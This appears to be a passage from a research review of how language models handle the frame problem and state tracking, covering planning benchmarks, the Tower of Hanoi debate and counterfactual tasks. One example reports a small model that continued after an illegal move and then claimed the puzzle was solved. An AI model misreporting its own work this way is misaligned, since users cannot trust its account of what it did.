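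The benchmark's paraphrased wording may have contributed. On a sample of questions without ramifications, GPT-4o did 11.2% better with the original, more uniform phrasing. Handa and colleagues also reviewed o1-preview's other answers and found that it could identify most of the dependent properties but often left some out, and that it had particular trouble with negated ones.

### Frame, ramification and qualification errors

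Wu and Liu sorted the mistakes of three standard models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) by three classic problems of reasoning about action: the frame, ramification and qualification problems. They did not count how often each type of error occurred, so their analysis can't show which was most common.

The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects without listing them all. Wu and Liu give the example of a model that moves a block from the top of another to the table and doesn't realise that the lower block is now clear. Whether this effect is indirect depends on how the rules are written. Handa and colleagues derive "clear" from the positions of the blocks, which makes it an indirect effect. In standard Blocksworld, the unstacking action explicitly makes the lower block clear, so a model that misses this has overlooked a direct effect.

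The qualification problem is that an action's success depends on more conditions than anyone can list. In Dennett's example, a knife might be too fragile to spread mayonnaise. Wu and Liu apply the term to two kinds of error. Models sometimes failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were met, and sometimes added preconditions of their own, which GPT-4o-mini did especially often. The term fits only loosely, because these puzzles list every condition. Adding one is therefore a mistake in a blocks puzzle, though it would be reasonable in a kitchen, where the list is never complete.

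Wu and Liu also built a system, ProRAC, that avoids many of the errors. It calls the model separately for each action, has it write out the new state of every object, and only then asks the question. In a transport domain called Mystery, this raised GPT-4o's score on questions about effects from 45.5% to 91.3%. GPT-4o could evidently apply most of the rules, but not reliably when it had to handle the whole sequence of actions in one answer.

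The method did badly in Visitall, where a robot moves around a grid. GPT-4o's score on questions about the whole state fell from 80% to 53%, although the percentages suggest there were only about 15 questions. Wu and Liu attribute the drop to the long list of connections between locations. Those connections never change, so the difficulty resembles the one that led logicians to look for an alternative to frame axioms.

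A reasoning model might use its chain of thought in the same way, writing down the state after each action. Keeping this record would require neither searching through alternatives nor judging what matters. Wu and Liu didn't test any reasoning models, so their results can't show whether such models do this.

### Newer models and Scratch programs

o1-preview is now more than two years old. A test from June 2026 puts similar questions to much newer models, in a harder setting. Lin (2026), in *ScratchWorld*, asked seven frontier models to predict what an action does in programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language.

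In one example, a player presses the right arrow in a fruit-catching game. The basket should move 40 units, but the edge of the stage stops it after 32. There it touches an apple, so the program deletes the apple, adds a point to the score and changes a penguin's costume. Only six of the 496 recorded properties change. A prediction that nothing happens would be 98.8% correct, so ordinary accuracy is almost useless here. Lin's main score gives credit only for correctly predicting the new value of a property that changed, and it penalises missed changes and predicted changes that don't happen.

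Given the state but not the program, the best of the seven models scored 30.0% on simple synthetic programs, and all seven scored 0% on projects made by real users. These results are weak evidence about the frame problem, because the models had to guess the rules. Showing the program raised every model's score by 22 to 52 points, but the best score was still only 55.4%. The remaining errors included missed changes, wrong values and invented changes. Invented changes break the law of inertia, so frame errors in the strict sense had not disappeared by mid-2026.

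The low scores don't mean that these models would fail Handa and colleagues' questions, because Scratch programs run several scripts at once and a correct answer often requires exact arithmetic. Lin also found that more reasoning effort helped some models but not others, which is weak support for the idea that longer thinking reliably fixes this kind of error.

### Checking an answer and finding one

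*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) compared o1-preview with standard models on seven types of question in 13 planning domains. One type, progression, is about what is true after a single action. Its questions draw on facts that stay true, those that stay false, those that become true and those that become false, so a model can't do well by assuming that everything changes or that nothing does.

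| Question | GPT-4o, true/false | o1-preview, true/false | GPT-4o, multiple choice | o1-preview, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action possible now? | 96.9% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 95.4% |
| What is true after this action? | 94.6% | 97.7% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| Can this fact ever become true? | 79.2% | 86.9% | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Can this action ever become possible? | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 85.0% |
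| Does this sequence reach the goal? | 61.5% | 90.0% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Does the plan need this action? | 88.5% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| Must this fact become true in every plan? | 95.4% | 98.5% | 79.2% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o already answered at least 90% of the progression questions correctly. The technical frame problem was evidently not much of an obstacle, even for a standard model, when a question concerned one action and a few facts. o1-preview's largest gains came on questions about what could happen further ahead, such as whether an action can ever become possible.

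Kokel and colleagues seem too harsh in reporting "no notable progress" by the o1 models on true/false questions, because they compared o1-preview with whichever standard model did best on each type of question. Those best scores average 87.0%, which no single standard model came close to. GPT-4o averaged 82.0%, and o1-preview averaged 89.6%.

The comparison also gave o1-preview an advantage. The standard models were limited to 1,024 tokens per answer, while o1-preview averaged 2,542 reasoning tokens per multiple-choice question. Its answers suggest that it went through the options one at a time before choosing, which is a small search among candidates supplied by the question.

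Training on similar questions can produce large gains without step-by-step reasoning. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small standard model, on questions from eight of the domains and had it answer directly. Its true/false score on progression rose from 52.5% to 97.5% in those domains, and from 50% to 80% in five domains it had not trained on. So if o1's training included puzzles of this type, part of its advantage could come from recall, although Granite clearly learned something that carried over to new domains.

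### Two abilities, and only one that improves

Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the two models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by testing the same models with their thinking mode on and off. It uses ACPBench Hard, a version of the benchmark without answer options, which has 1,040 questions, 130 for each of eight tasks. For example, the model must list every possible action instead of judging whether a given action is possible.

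They then asked whether a single planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest statistical model, each language model has one ability and each question one difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. The version they preferred has two abilities, and a question requires both:

Chance of a correct answer = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂)

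Here a₁ and a₂ are the language model's abilities, d₁ and d₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength on one part can't make up for weakness on the other. A language model with a 90% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other gets the question right 9% of the time.

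The two-ability model fitted the data better than the single-ability model, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. But it was only slightly better at predicting held-out answers, getting 86.1% right compared with 84.7%. The stronger evidence for two abilities is how differently they responded to thinking.

Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning matters most for checking whether actions are possible, updating the state and finding the first faulty step in a plan. Structural enumeration matters most for working out what can ever happen and for finding landmarks, the facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan. Turning on thinking raised the estimated operational ability by 1.81 and lowered the structural one by 0.39. On the formula's scale, these changes would turn a 50% chance into about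 86% and about 40%, respectively. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration.

At first sight, this counts against the search explanation. Questions about what can ever happen most obviously require exploring many possibilities, so a model that used its reasoning tokens to search should have improved most on those. Instead, thinking helped mainly where the model had to apply given rules carefully, which looks more like the bookkeeping that Wu and Liu organised from outside.

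But a model that searched might have failed in the same way. In one logistics problem, more than 200,000 states lie within eight steps of the start, too many for any model to list within the 32,768-token limit on its thinking. Some tasks were also so hard that an improvement would barely have shown. Across all the tests, models asked to name an action that could never become possible succeeded only about 3% of the time.

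Such questions can be answered without exhaustive search. In a logistics task, one model had to name an action that could never become possible. A correct answer was to unload a package from the airplane at a location without an airport, since the airplane could never get there. Seeing this requires one relevant fact and no search. The model instead named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately, because it had misjudged which locations were airports. Failures like this are evidence of a problem with identifying relevant facts at least as much as a problem with search.

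Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models in the study by Huang and colleagues, could often use the results of a search that it couldn't carry out itself. When Huang and colleagues gave it a computed list of everything that could become true, its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 55% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem.

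This helps explain why o1-preview did so much better than GPT-4o at judging which actions could ever become possible. Kokel and colleagues supplied the options, so o1-preview only had to check them. The models Huang and colleagues tested also did far better when they were given options. With thinking on, they scored 69% on multiple-choice questions about reachable actions and 2.8% when they had to find an answer themselves.

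All the models in the study were small and open, with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger models may not have the same weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved some of the disguised Sokoban tasks, which requires avoiding pushes that put the goal out of reach. The distinction between the two abilities may also partly reflect how the benchmark divides its tasks.

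## Keeping track of a state over many steps

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, turning on thinking mainly helped models apply given rules carefully, step by step. One theoretical explanation is that transformers, the network design used in nearly all large language models, are poorly suited to some kinds of state tracking when they answer immediately. State tracking means keeping an accurate account of a situation through a sequence of changes.

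### Why one pass may not be enough

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each layer works on the whole input at once, which is fast but limits how many calculations can build on one another in a single pass.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>, roughly those that a circuit can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Another class, NC<sup>1</sup>, allows circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. Its hardest problems include following certain finite automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and switch between a fixed number of states. Complexity theorists generally assume that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer can follow every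 such machine through inputs of every length unless it writes something down along the way.

Some sequences of changes are easy to track. After many presses of a light switch, the light's state depends only on whether the number of presses was odd or even, not on their order. Swaps are harder to track, such as when five cups each hold one object and someone repeatedly exchanges the contents of two cups.

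| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | ring | die | button |
| Swap cups 1 and 2 | key | coin | ring | die | button |
| Swap cups 2 and 5 | key | button | ring | die | coin |
| Swap cups 1 and 5 | coin | button | ring | die | key |
| Swap cups 3 and 5 | coin | button | key | die | ring |

The coin ends up in cup 1. If the first two swaps had happened in the opposite order, it would have ended up in cup 2. Whether the third swap moves the coin depends on where the second left it, which in turn depends on the first. A model that answers immediately has to work through these dependencies within its layers, but one that writes out each row needs only the latest row and the next swap. Each step then takes the same amount of work, however many came before.

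Tracking such rearrangements becomes as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> once there are five objects. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that when a transformer combined rearrangements of this kind without written steps, its accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five answers.

How much the transformer writes also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal show that it gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can follow any finite automaton. The result has held up. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, lists as known that a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful.

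These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they imply little about short ones. A network can merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. Large models have dozens of layers, so if one loses track after two or three changes, the theoretical limit is probably not the reason.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that training will find a method that works. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write out its steps while tracking several variables. It reached 100% accuracy on sequences as long as those it had trained on. On longer sequences, with up to 100 changes, it scored 7% after training on up to 10 changes and 88% after training on up to 40. A version that carried a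 compact state forward as it read scored 34% and 98% in the same two cases. Writing out the steps made a general method possible, but the method the model learned only partly carried over to longer sequences.

### What a written state adds

Each row of the cup table repeats the contents of three cups that nobody touched. Copying them applies the law of inertia in writing. This works because the rule for a swap makes it obvious which two entries change. Writing out the table doesn't help the model identify them. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the coin is in cup 1. If a model copied "the lamp is off" from row to row because no swap mentions the lamp, its record would be wrong whenever the coin was in cup 1.

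Writing down the state gives a model memory and extra steps of calculation, if the model uses what it writes. This makes an existing solution to the technical frame problem easier to apply reliably, but it doesn't solve the problem itself.

Copying the full state also takes more space as the number of properties grows. Five cups need few entries, but a household with 1,000 properties would need 1,000 entries after every action, nearly all of them unchanged. A more efficient method is to record only the changes and look back for the latest relevant one when a question comes. This resembles McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, and there is now some evidence that language models do something similar internally.

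### Boxes, swaps and running sums

In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the best-known test of state tracking in ordinary language. Seven boxes hold various objects. Box 1 might start with a peach in it. Someone then puts a watch into box 1, removes a jar from box 2, and moves an apple from box 0 to box 1. The model has to complete the sentence "Box 1 contains the". The right answer includes the peach, although none of the actions involved it.

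*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) recounts that early models trained only on text failed entirely to track state, even with 175 billion parameters, and that the ability first appeared in GPT-3.5, which had trained heavily on code. Follow-up work in 2024 found it in open models with 13 billion parameters after extra training on code. Code may help because a program's variables also keep their values until something changes them.

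*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how accuracy changes with the number of updates. In one task, three people stand in a line and repeatedly swap places, and the model has to say whether one of them is now to the left or right of another. Guessing would be right about half the time. Each score comes from 50 sequences.

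| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answering directly | 95% | 54% | 48% | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, writing its steps | 97% | 85% | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B, answering directly | 100% | 82% | 54% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B, writing its steps | 96% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
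| GPT-4o, writing its steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The first column shows that the models understood the question. Writing helped Llama 3 70B a lot, but GPT-3.5 was guessing after two or three swaps with or without it, so a place to keep the state was not enough for that model. GPT-4o hardly needed to write. Three people can stand in only six orders, and the theoretical limit doesn't apply to so few.

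None of these was a reasoning model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested several reasoning models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives a series of words and has to keep a running sum of their numbers. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest series each model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy.

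Standard models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, could handle no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, handled over 100. The scores of four other reasoning models give a rough estimate of how often they made errors. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets all n steps right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. Setting p<sup>n</sup> to 0.8 gives an error rate of about 0.223/n per step.

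| Model | Longest sum at 80% accuracy | Implied steps per error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

These results show a big improvement in careful execution, but they have little to do with the frame problem. A running sum is a single number that changes at every step, so the models never had to work out what a step leaves unchanged. Addition also gives the same result in any order, so a transformer could in theory do much of it in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. The standard models' six-word limit therefore came from what they had learned rather than from their architecture.

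Sinha and colleagues planted wrong sums in the record of earlier turns, in a version of the task with one word per turn. Standard models' error rate rose with the number of planted errors, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on stayed accurate even when every earlier sum was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those sums, and the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Either of these could have protected them from the planted mistakes.

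### Reconstructing a state when asked

A correct answer about box 1 doesn't show that the model kept track of box 1 as it read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of three standard models while the models did Kim and Schuster's task without writing any steps. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a particular fact from that activity.

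Probing evidence suggests that CodeLlama-13B didn't update a full picture of the boxes as it read. If it had, probes applied just before the model answered should have been able to find each object's location. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that only tested whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. There was also no sign that the model worked through the changes in order from one layer to the next. It apparently gathered the relevant facts in parallel once it had identified the relevant box. These results aren't conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

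If this is right, the models got some of the law of inertia without extra work. The peach stays in box 1 because an earlier step put it there and no later step took it out, so the model doesn't have to copy its location forward. The model also never works out the contents of boxes that nobody asks about. But the question names the box, so the model doesn't have to discover what is relevant.

The shortcut breaks down when an object is removed. To handle "remove the jar from box 2", the models attached a kind of tag to the jar that made them less likely to name it, whichever box the question was about. This works while the jar has only one possible location. It should fail if, for example, another box also holds a jar, because an action on one box would then change the answer about another. That would violate the law of inertia, and more careful step-by-step work wouldn't necessarily prevent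 it. Tang and colleagues used their account of the tag to predict several new kinds of failure, and then observed them. Cancelling the tag fixed part of the problem.

A model can't solve the cup puzzle just by looking for mentions of the coin, because an instruction like "swap cups 1 and 5" can move the coin without mentioning it. Instructions in the box task, such as "remove the jar", name the object. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models therefore had little need to keep a running state in that task. They didn't study reasoning models, which can write the state down and refer back to it.

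People also lose track. In a paper published in August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron compared language models with 48 native English speakers, who read short stories about people carrying objects between places. The participants' free answers were correct 87.2% of the time with one object in one place, and 65.0% of the time with three objects and interleaved moves. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both standard models, stayed close to 100% throughout. A model with only 410 million parameters performed about as well as the participants when Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers. Models also did well when the objects had made-up names, which is some evidence that they weren't relying on recall.

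The participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, and couldn't go back to the text, whereas a model has the whole story available while it answers. The participants also had to say where an object was, which is often easier than listing a box's contents, because the last place mentioned with the object may be the answer. Even so, few people would conclude from a score of 65% that the participants couldn't work out what moving an object changes, and similar mistakes by a language model shouldn't count as strong evidence that the model can't.

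### Apple's puzzles

The argument about long sequences became public in June 2025, when researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of four puzzles. They chose these puzzles because they could make each one larger without changing its rules and check every move with a program.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Where most models were failing |
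|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Exchange n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, never moving backwards | (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
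| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one | Grows roughly in line with n | Varied, but near zero by 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to around zero.

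The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, usually with much of their 64,000-token budget unused. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. This was unexpected because a search that hadn't found a solution would normally continue until it found one or ran out of tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is strong evidence of a problem with execution, because the supplied procedure determines every move. The model has to shift all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then shift the others on top of it. The procedure for Checker Jumping is much less helpful because the model still has to search, trying every legal move and going back when stuck.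 Shojaee and colleagues describe both experiments as only requiring the models to execute prescribed steps, which isn't accurate for Checker Jumping.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and barred tools

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the first well-known reply and appeared within days. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models reached their token limit. An early version calculated that a 64,000-token limit would stop them at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse very well, but it wrongly assumed that they had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step. If they list the moves only once, at about 10 tokens per move, the limit is 12 or 13 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens.

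Lawsen then suggested that models stop early because the answer would be long, and cited outputs that gave this reason. That may explain some of the failures on the largest puzzles. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Stopping early doesn't explain this, because the moves before the stopping point would still have been correct.

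Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the original study had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models had already failed at three pairs. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

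*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) raised the problem of accumulating errors. The Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes 8,191 moves, and a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would complete them all only 44% of the time. Errors do accumulate, but Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate. If an error rate of about one move in 45 explained the failures on eight disks, the same model would solve five disks, which take 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved them almost every time, so its moves evidently became less reliable as the puzzle grew. It sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

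Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a full list of moves, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This result is weak evidence about state tracking, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could easily have recalled, and the computer that runs it keeps track of the disks.

Khan and colleagues objected that the models in Apple's study couldn't write and run code, and their own test was more informative. Without tools, o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes wrongly declared such puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved it by writing an exhaustive search. That search was too slow for 20 pairs and a four-person boat, and GPT-4o produced an invalid plan. o4-mini's first method also failed, but it detected the failure by simulating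 the moves, switched methods and succeeded.

To write such a simulation, a model has to specify correctly what each crossing changes, so these models could represent the effects of the actions. The computer then tracked the state and did most of the search. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they barred tools for this reason, and compared the ban to a mathematics exam that requires integration by hand. The ban is fair for measuring execution, but it makes the test a poor guide to whether a model understands what an action does.

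### Errors of execution and errors about what changes

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication of the Apple study, helps to separate these abilities. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages. Each prompt showed the current position and asked for only the next few moves, so the model didn't have to write a long answer or remember many earlier moves. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. However, the new format may have added a difficulty, because the model had to work out its moves from a position in the middle of the solution instead of continuing a pattern it had started.

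When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without making progress. They apparently kept track of the disks well enough to obey the rules but failed to choose moves that led to the goal.

The River Crossing results were more surprising, because length alone was not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has an easy routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but each is much like the last. The smaller puzzle has few valid solutions and no such routine, so the model has to search.

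Other failures do involve the state itself. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model run with thinking turned off, to move seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. The paper marks move 23 as the first illegal one. The model continued for another 40 moves and then reported that every disk had arrived. In one of Shojaee and colleagues' examples, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly recorded that two actors were on the right bank and both agents on the left, but misapplied a rule and concluded that this arrangement was illegal.

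None of these cases suggests that the models misunderstood what a single move changes. In Sinha and colleagues' task, for example, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, yet with thinking turned off its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The removal tag that Tang and colleagues found, by contrast, can produce a wrong answer after a single action.

Most models in Apple's study were failing on the Tower of Hanoi at 255 moves, but newer models have completed much longer tasks. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one answer, and in a study by Corrêa and colleagues it wrote a valid 1,729-step elevator plan without tools. These results make it hard to argue that reasoning models in general break down after a few hundred steps, though they don't show how many disks GPT-5 could move in the Tower of Hanoi.

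In the Tower of Hanoi, a list of moves alone can't show whether a model is tracking every disk's position or only continuing a familiar pattern. Asking it to write every disk's position after every move would show which, but the shortest solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, so the model would have to write 2,040 entries. All but 255 of those entries would repeat the disk's previous position.

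## Tasks that change a familiar rule

The Tower of Hanoi has the same rules wherever it appears, and its solution may occur many times in a model's training data. An experimenter can make a memorized solution less useful by creating a counterfactual task, which is a familiar task with one default rule or fact changed. If a model does much worse on this task than on the ordinary version, it was probably relying on something that only worked under the usual rule. Renaming the terms in a planning task is a milder test because the rules stay the same.

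### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 comparisons of this kind. They treat a task as a function whose output depends on an input and a set of background conditions. Each comparison pairs an ordinary version, which uses the conditions that most text assumes, with a version that changes those conditions but needs the same general procedure. In the simplest case, the input is a pair of two-digit numbers and the base changes from 10 to 9.

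Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" means nine, and a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. Here is 27 + 46 in both bases:

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the right-hand digits | 7 and 6 make thirteen | 7 and 6 make thirteen |
| Take out one full group | One ten, with three left over | One nine, with four left over |
| Write and carry | Write 3, carry 1 | Write 4, carry 1 |
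| Add the left-hand digits and the carry | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 |
| Answer | 73 | 74 |

Addition in base 9 differs from addition in base 10 only in the size of a full group, which is nine instead of ten. The digits still line up in columns, the work still runs from right to left, and seven and six still make thirteen. An instruction to use base 9 doesn't specify any of this. The solver has to recognize that the new base affects only carrying, much as someone who moves a block has to recognize which facts about the other blocks still hold. Some sums are the same in both bases. For example, 23 + 45 is 68 in either one, because neither column reaches nine.

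That connects the task to the technical frame problem. Its connection to the relevance problem is much weaker, because the solver is told of the change in the prompt and has only two numbers to consider.

The three explanations predict different results here too. A model that relied on recall would tend to answer 73. A model that revised only the affected step should get 74 with little extra effort. One that had to try things out and check them might also get 74, but use many more tokens.

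### GPT-4's results

Wu and colleagues tested four standard models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. These are its scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Ordinary version | Changed version | Check that it understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program returns, with list positions counted from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
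| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

The checks were simpler questions about the changed rule, such as which number comes next in base 9 or where the knights start. They rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had ignored or misread the instruction.

The chess result is the most informative. GPT-4 always correctly located the swapped pieces, but it did little better than guessing when judging whether moves were legal. Knights still move the same way, but one that starts on c1 instead of b1 can move first to b3 or d3 and no longer to a3 or c3. GPT-4 got the direct effect of the change right but usually failed to work out its consequences, which resembles the ramification errors that GPT-4o made in the tests by Handa and colleagues.

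### Are the changed versions simply harder?

Wu and colleagues take seriously the objection that base-9 addition might be harder than ordinary addition for anyone. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. In another of their tasks, the model had to name a note from a famous melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

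The other number bases help separate familiarity from difficulty, and familiarity explains GPT-4's scores much better. Base 8 is further from base 10 than base 9 is, and its sums are longer, but it's more common in text because programmers use it. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 97.3% and 48.1%. Base 16 needs six extra digits, yet without examples GPT-4 did better in it (74.0%) than in the rarer base 11 (56.5%). If difficulty explained the gaps, GPT-4 should have done better in base 9 than in base 8, and better in base 11 than in base 16.

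GPT-4 also evidently had much of the ability it needed for the base 9 task but failed to use it without help. With 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose to 88.4%. This closed most of the gap, though Wu and colleagues stress that some of it remained.

The study doesn't compare the models with people. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under time pressure but could adapt given enough time to think and correct themselves. That seems right, so extra reasoning tokens on a changed task shouldn't count as a failure, though they do show that the change made the task harder for the model.

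### Common and rare versions of the same task

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview five pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version that is common on the internet and one that is rare. For example, the common acronym task uses the first letter of each word, and the rare one uses the second. Five earlier models had done much worse on at least some of the rare versions, but o1-preview did about equally well on both versions in all five pairs, scoring 100% and 99.9% on the acronym tasks.

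The gap had closed on these tasks, but they may have been too easy to reveal a remaining weakness, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. One task was to sort a list of words. When every word began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The other task was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved along the alphabet, by 13 places in the common version and 12 in the rare one. o1-preview did equally well on both versions when the message was a likely piece of English, but better on the common version when the message was less likely.

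Greater difficulty doesn't easily explain the cipher result, because shifting letters by 12 places takes the same steps as shifting them by 13. The one small difference is that a shift of 13 gives the same result in either direction, since the alphabet has 26 letters, so a model that shifts the wrong way still gets the right answer. But this advantage should have helped with likely messages too.

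o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare version of the ciphers and acronyms than on the common one, but almost the same number on both versions of the other three tasks. For acronyms, part of the increase may come from the way language models process text, in chunks that often contain several letters, which could make a second letter harder to pick out than a first. Overall, o1-preview handled some changes without noticeably more tokens and made up for others by using more.

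McCoy and colleagues also found that o1-preview's accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The rule determines every letter, so how ordinary the message is shouldn't matter. They suggest that the bias toward likely messages enters either as the model writes its reasoning or as it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. In both cases, o1-preview was apparently combining the given rule with an expectation about what the answer would look like. That expectation is a form of recall, and it helps with most messages.

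### Invented rules and fictional worlds

Another approach is to invent rules. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) has 125 rules, with ten questions for each. Most of the rules were adapted from known ones so that they would not match common training data. The test has no ordinary version for comparison, so it measures how well a model applies an unfamiliar rule, but not how much the unfamiliarity lowers its performance.

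| Type of rule (250 questions each) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematical symbols | 86.0% | 88.8% | +2.8 |
| New rules of logic | 52.4% | 63.2% | +10.8 |
| New ciphers | 42.8% | 82.8% | +40.0 |
| New puzzles | 16.8% | 36.8% | +20.0 |
| Fictional worlds | 92.0% | 92.8% | +0.8 |

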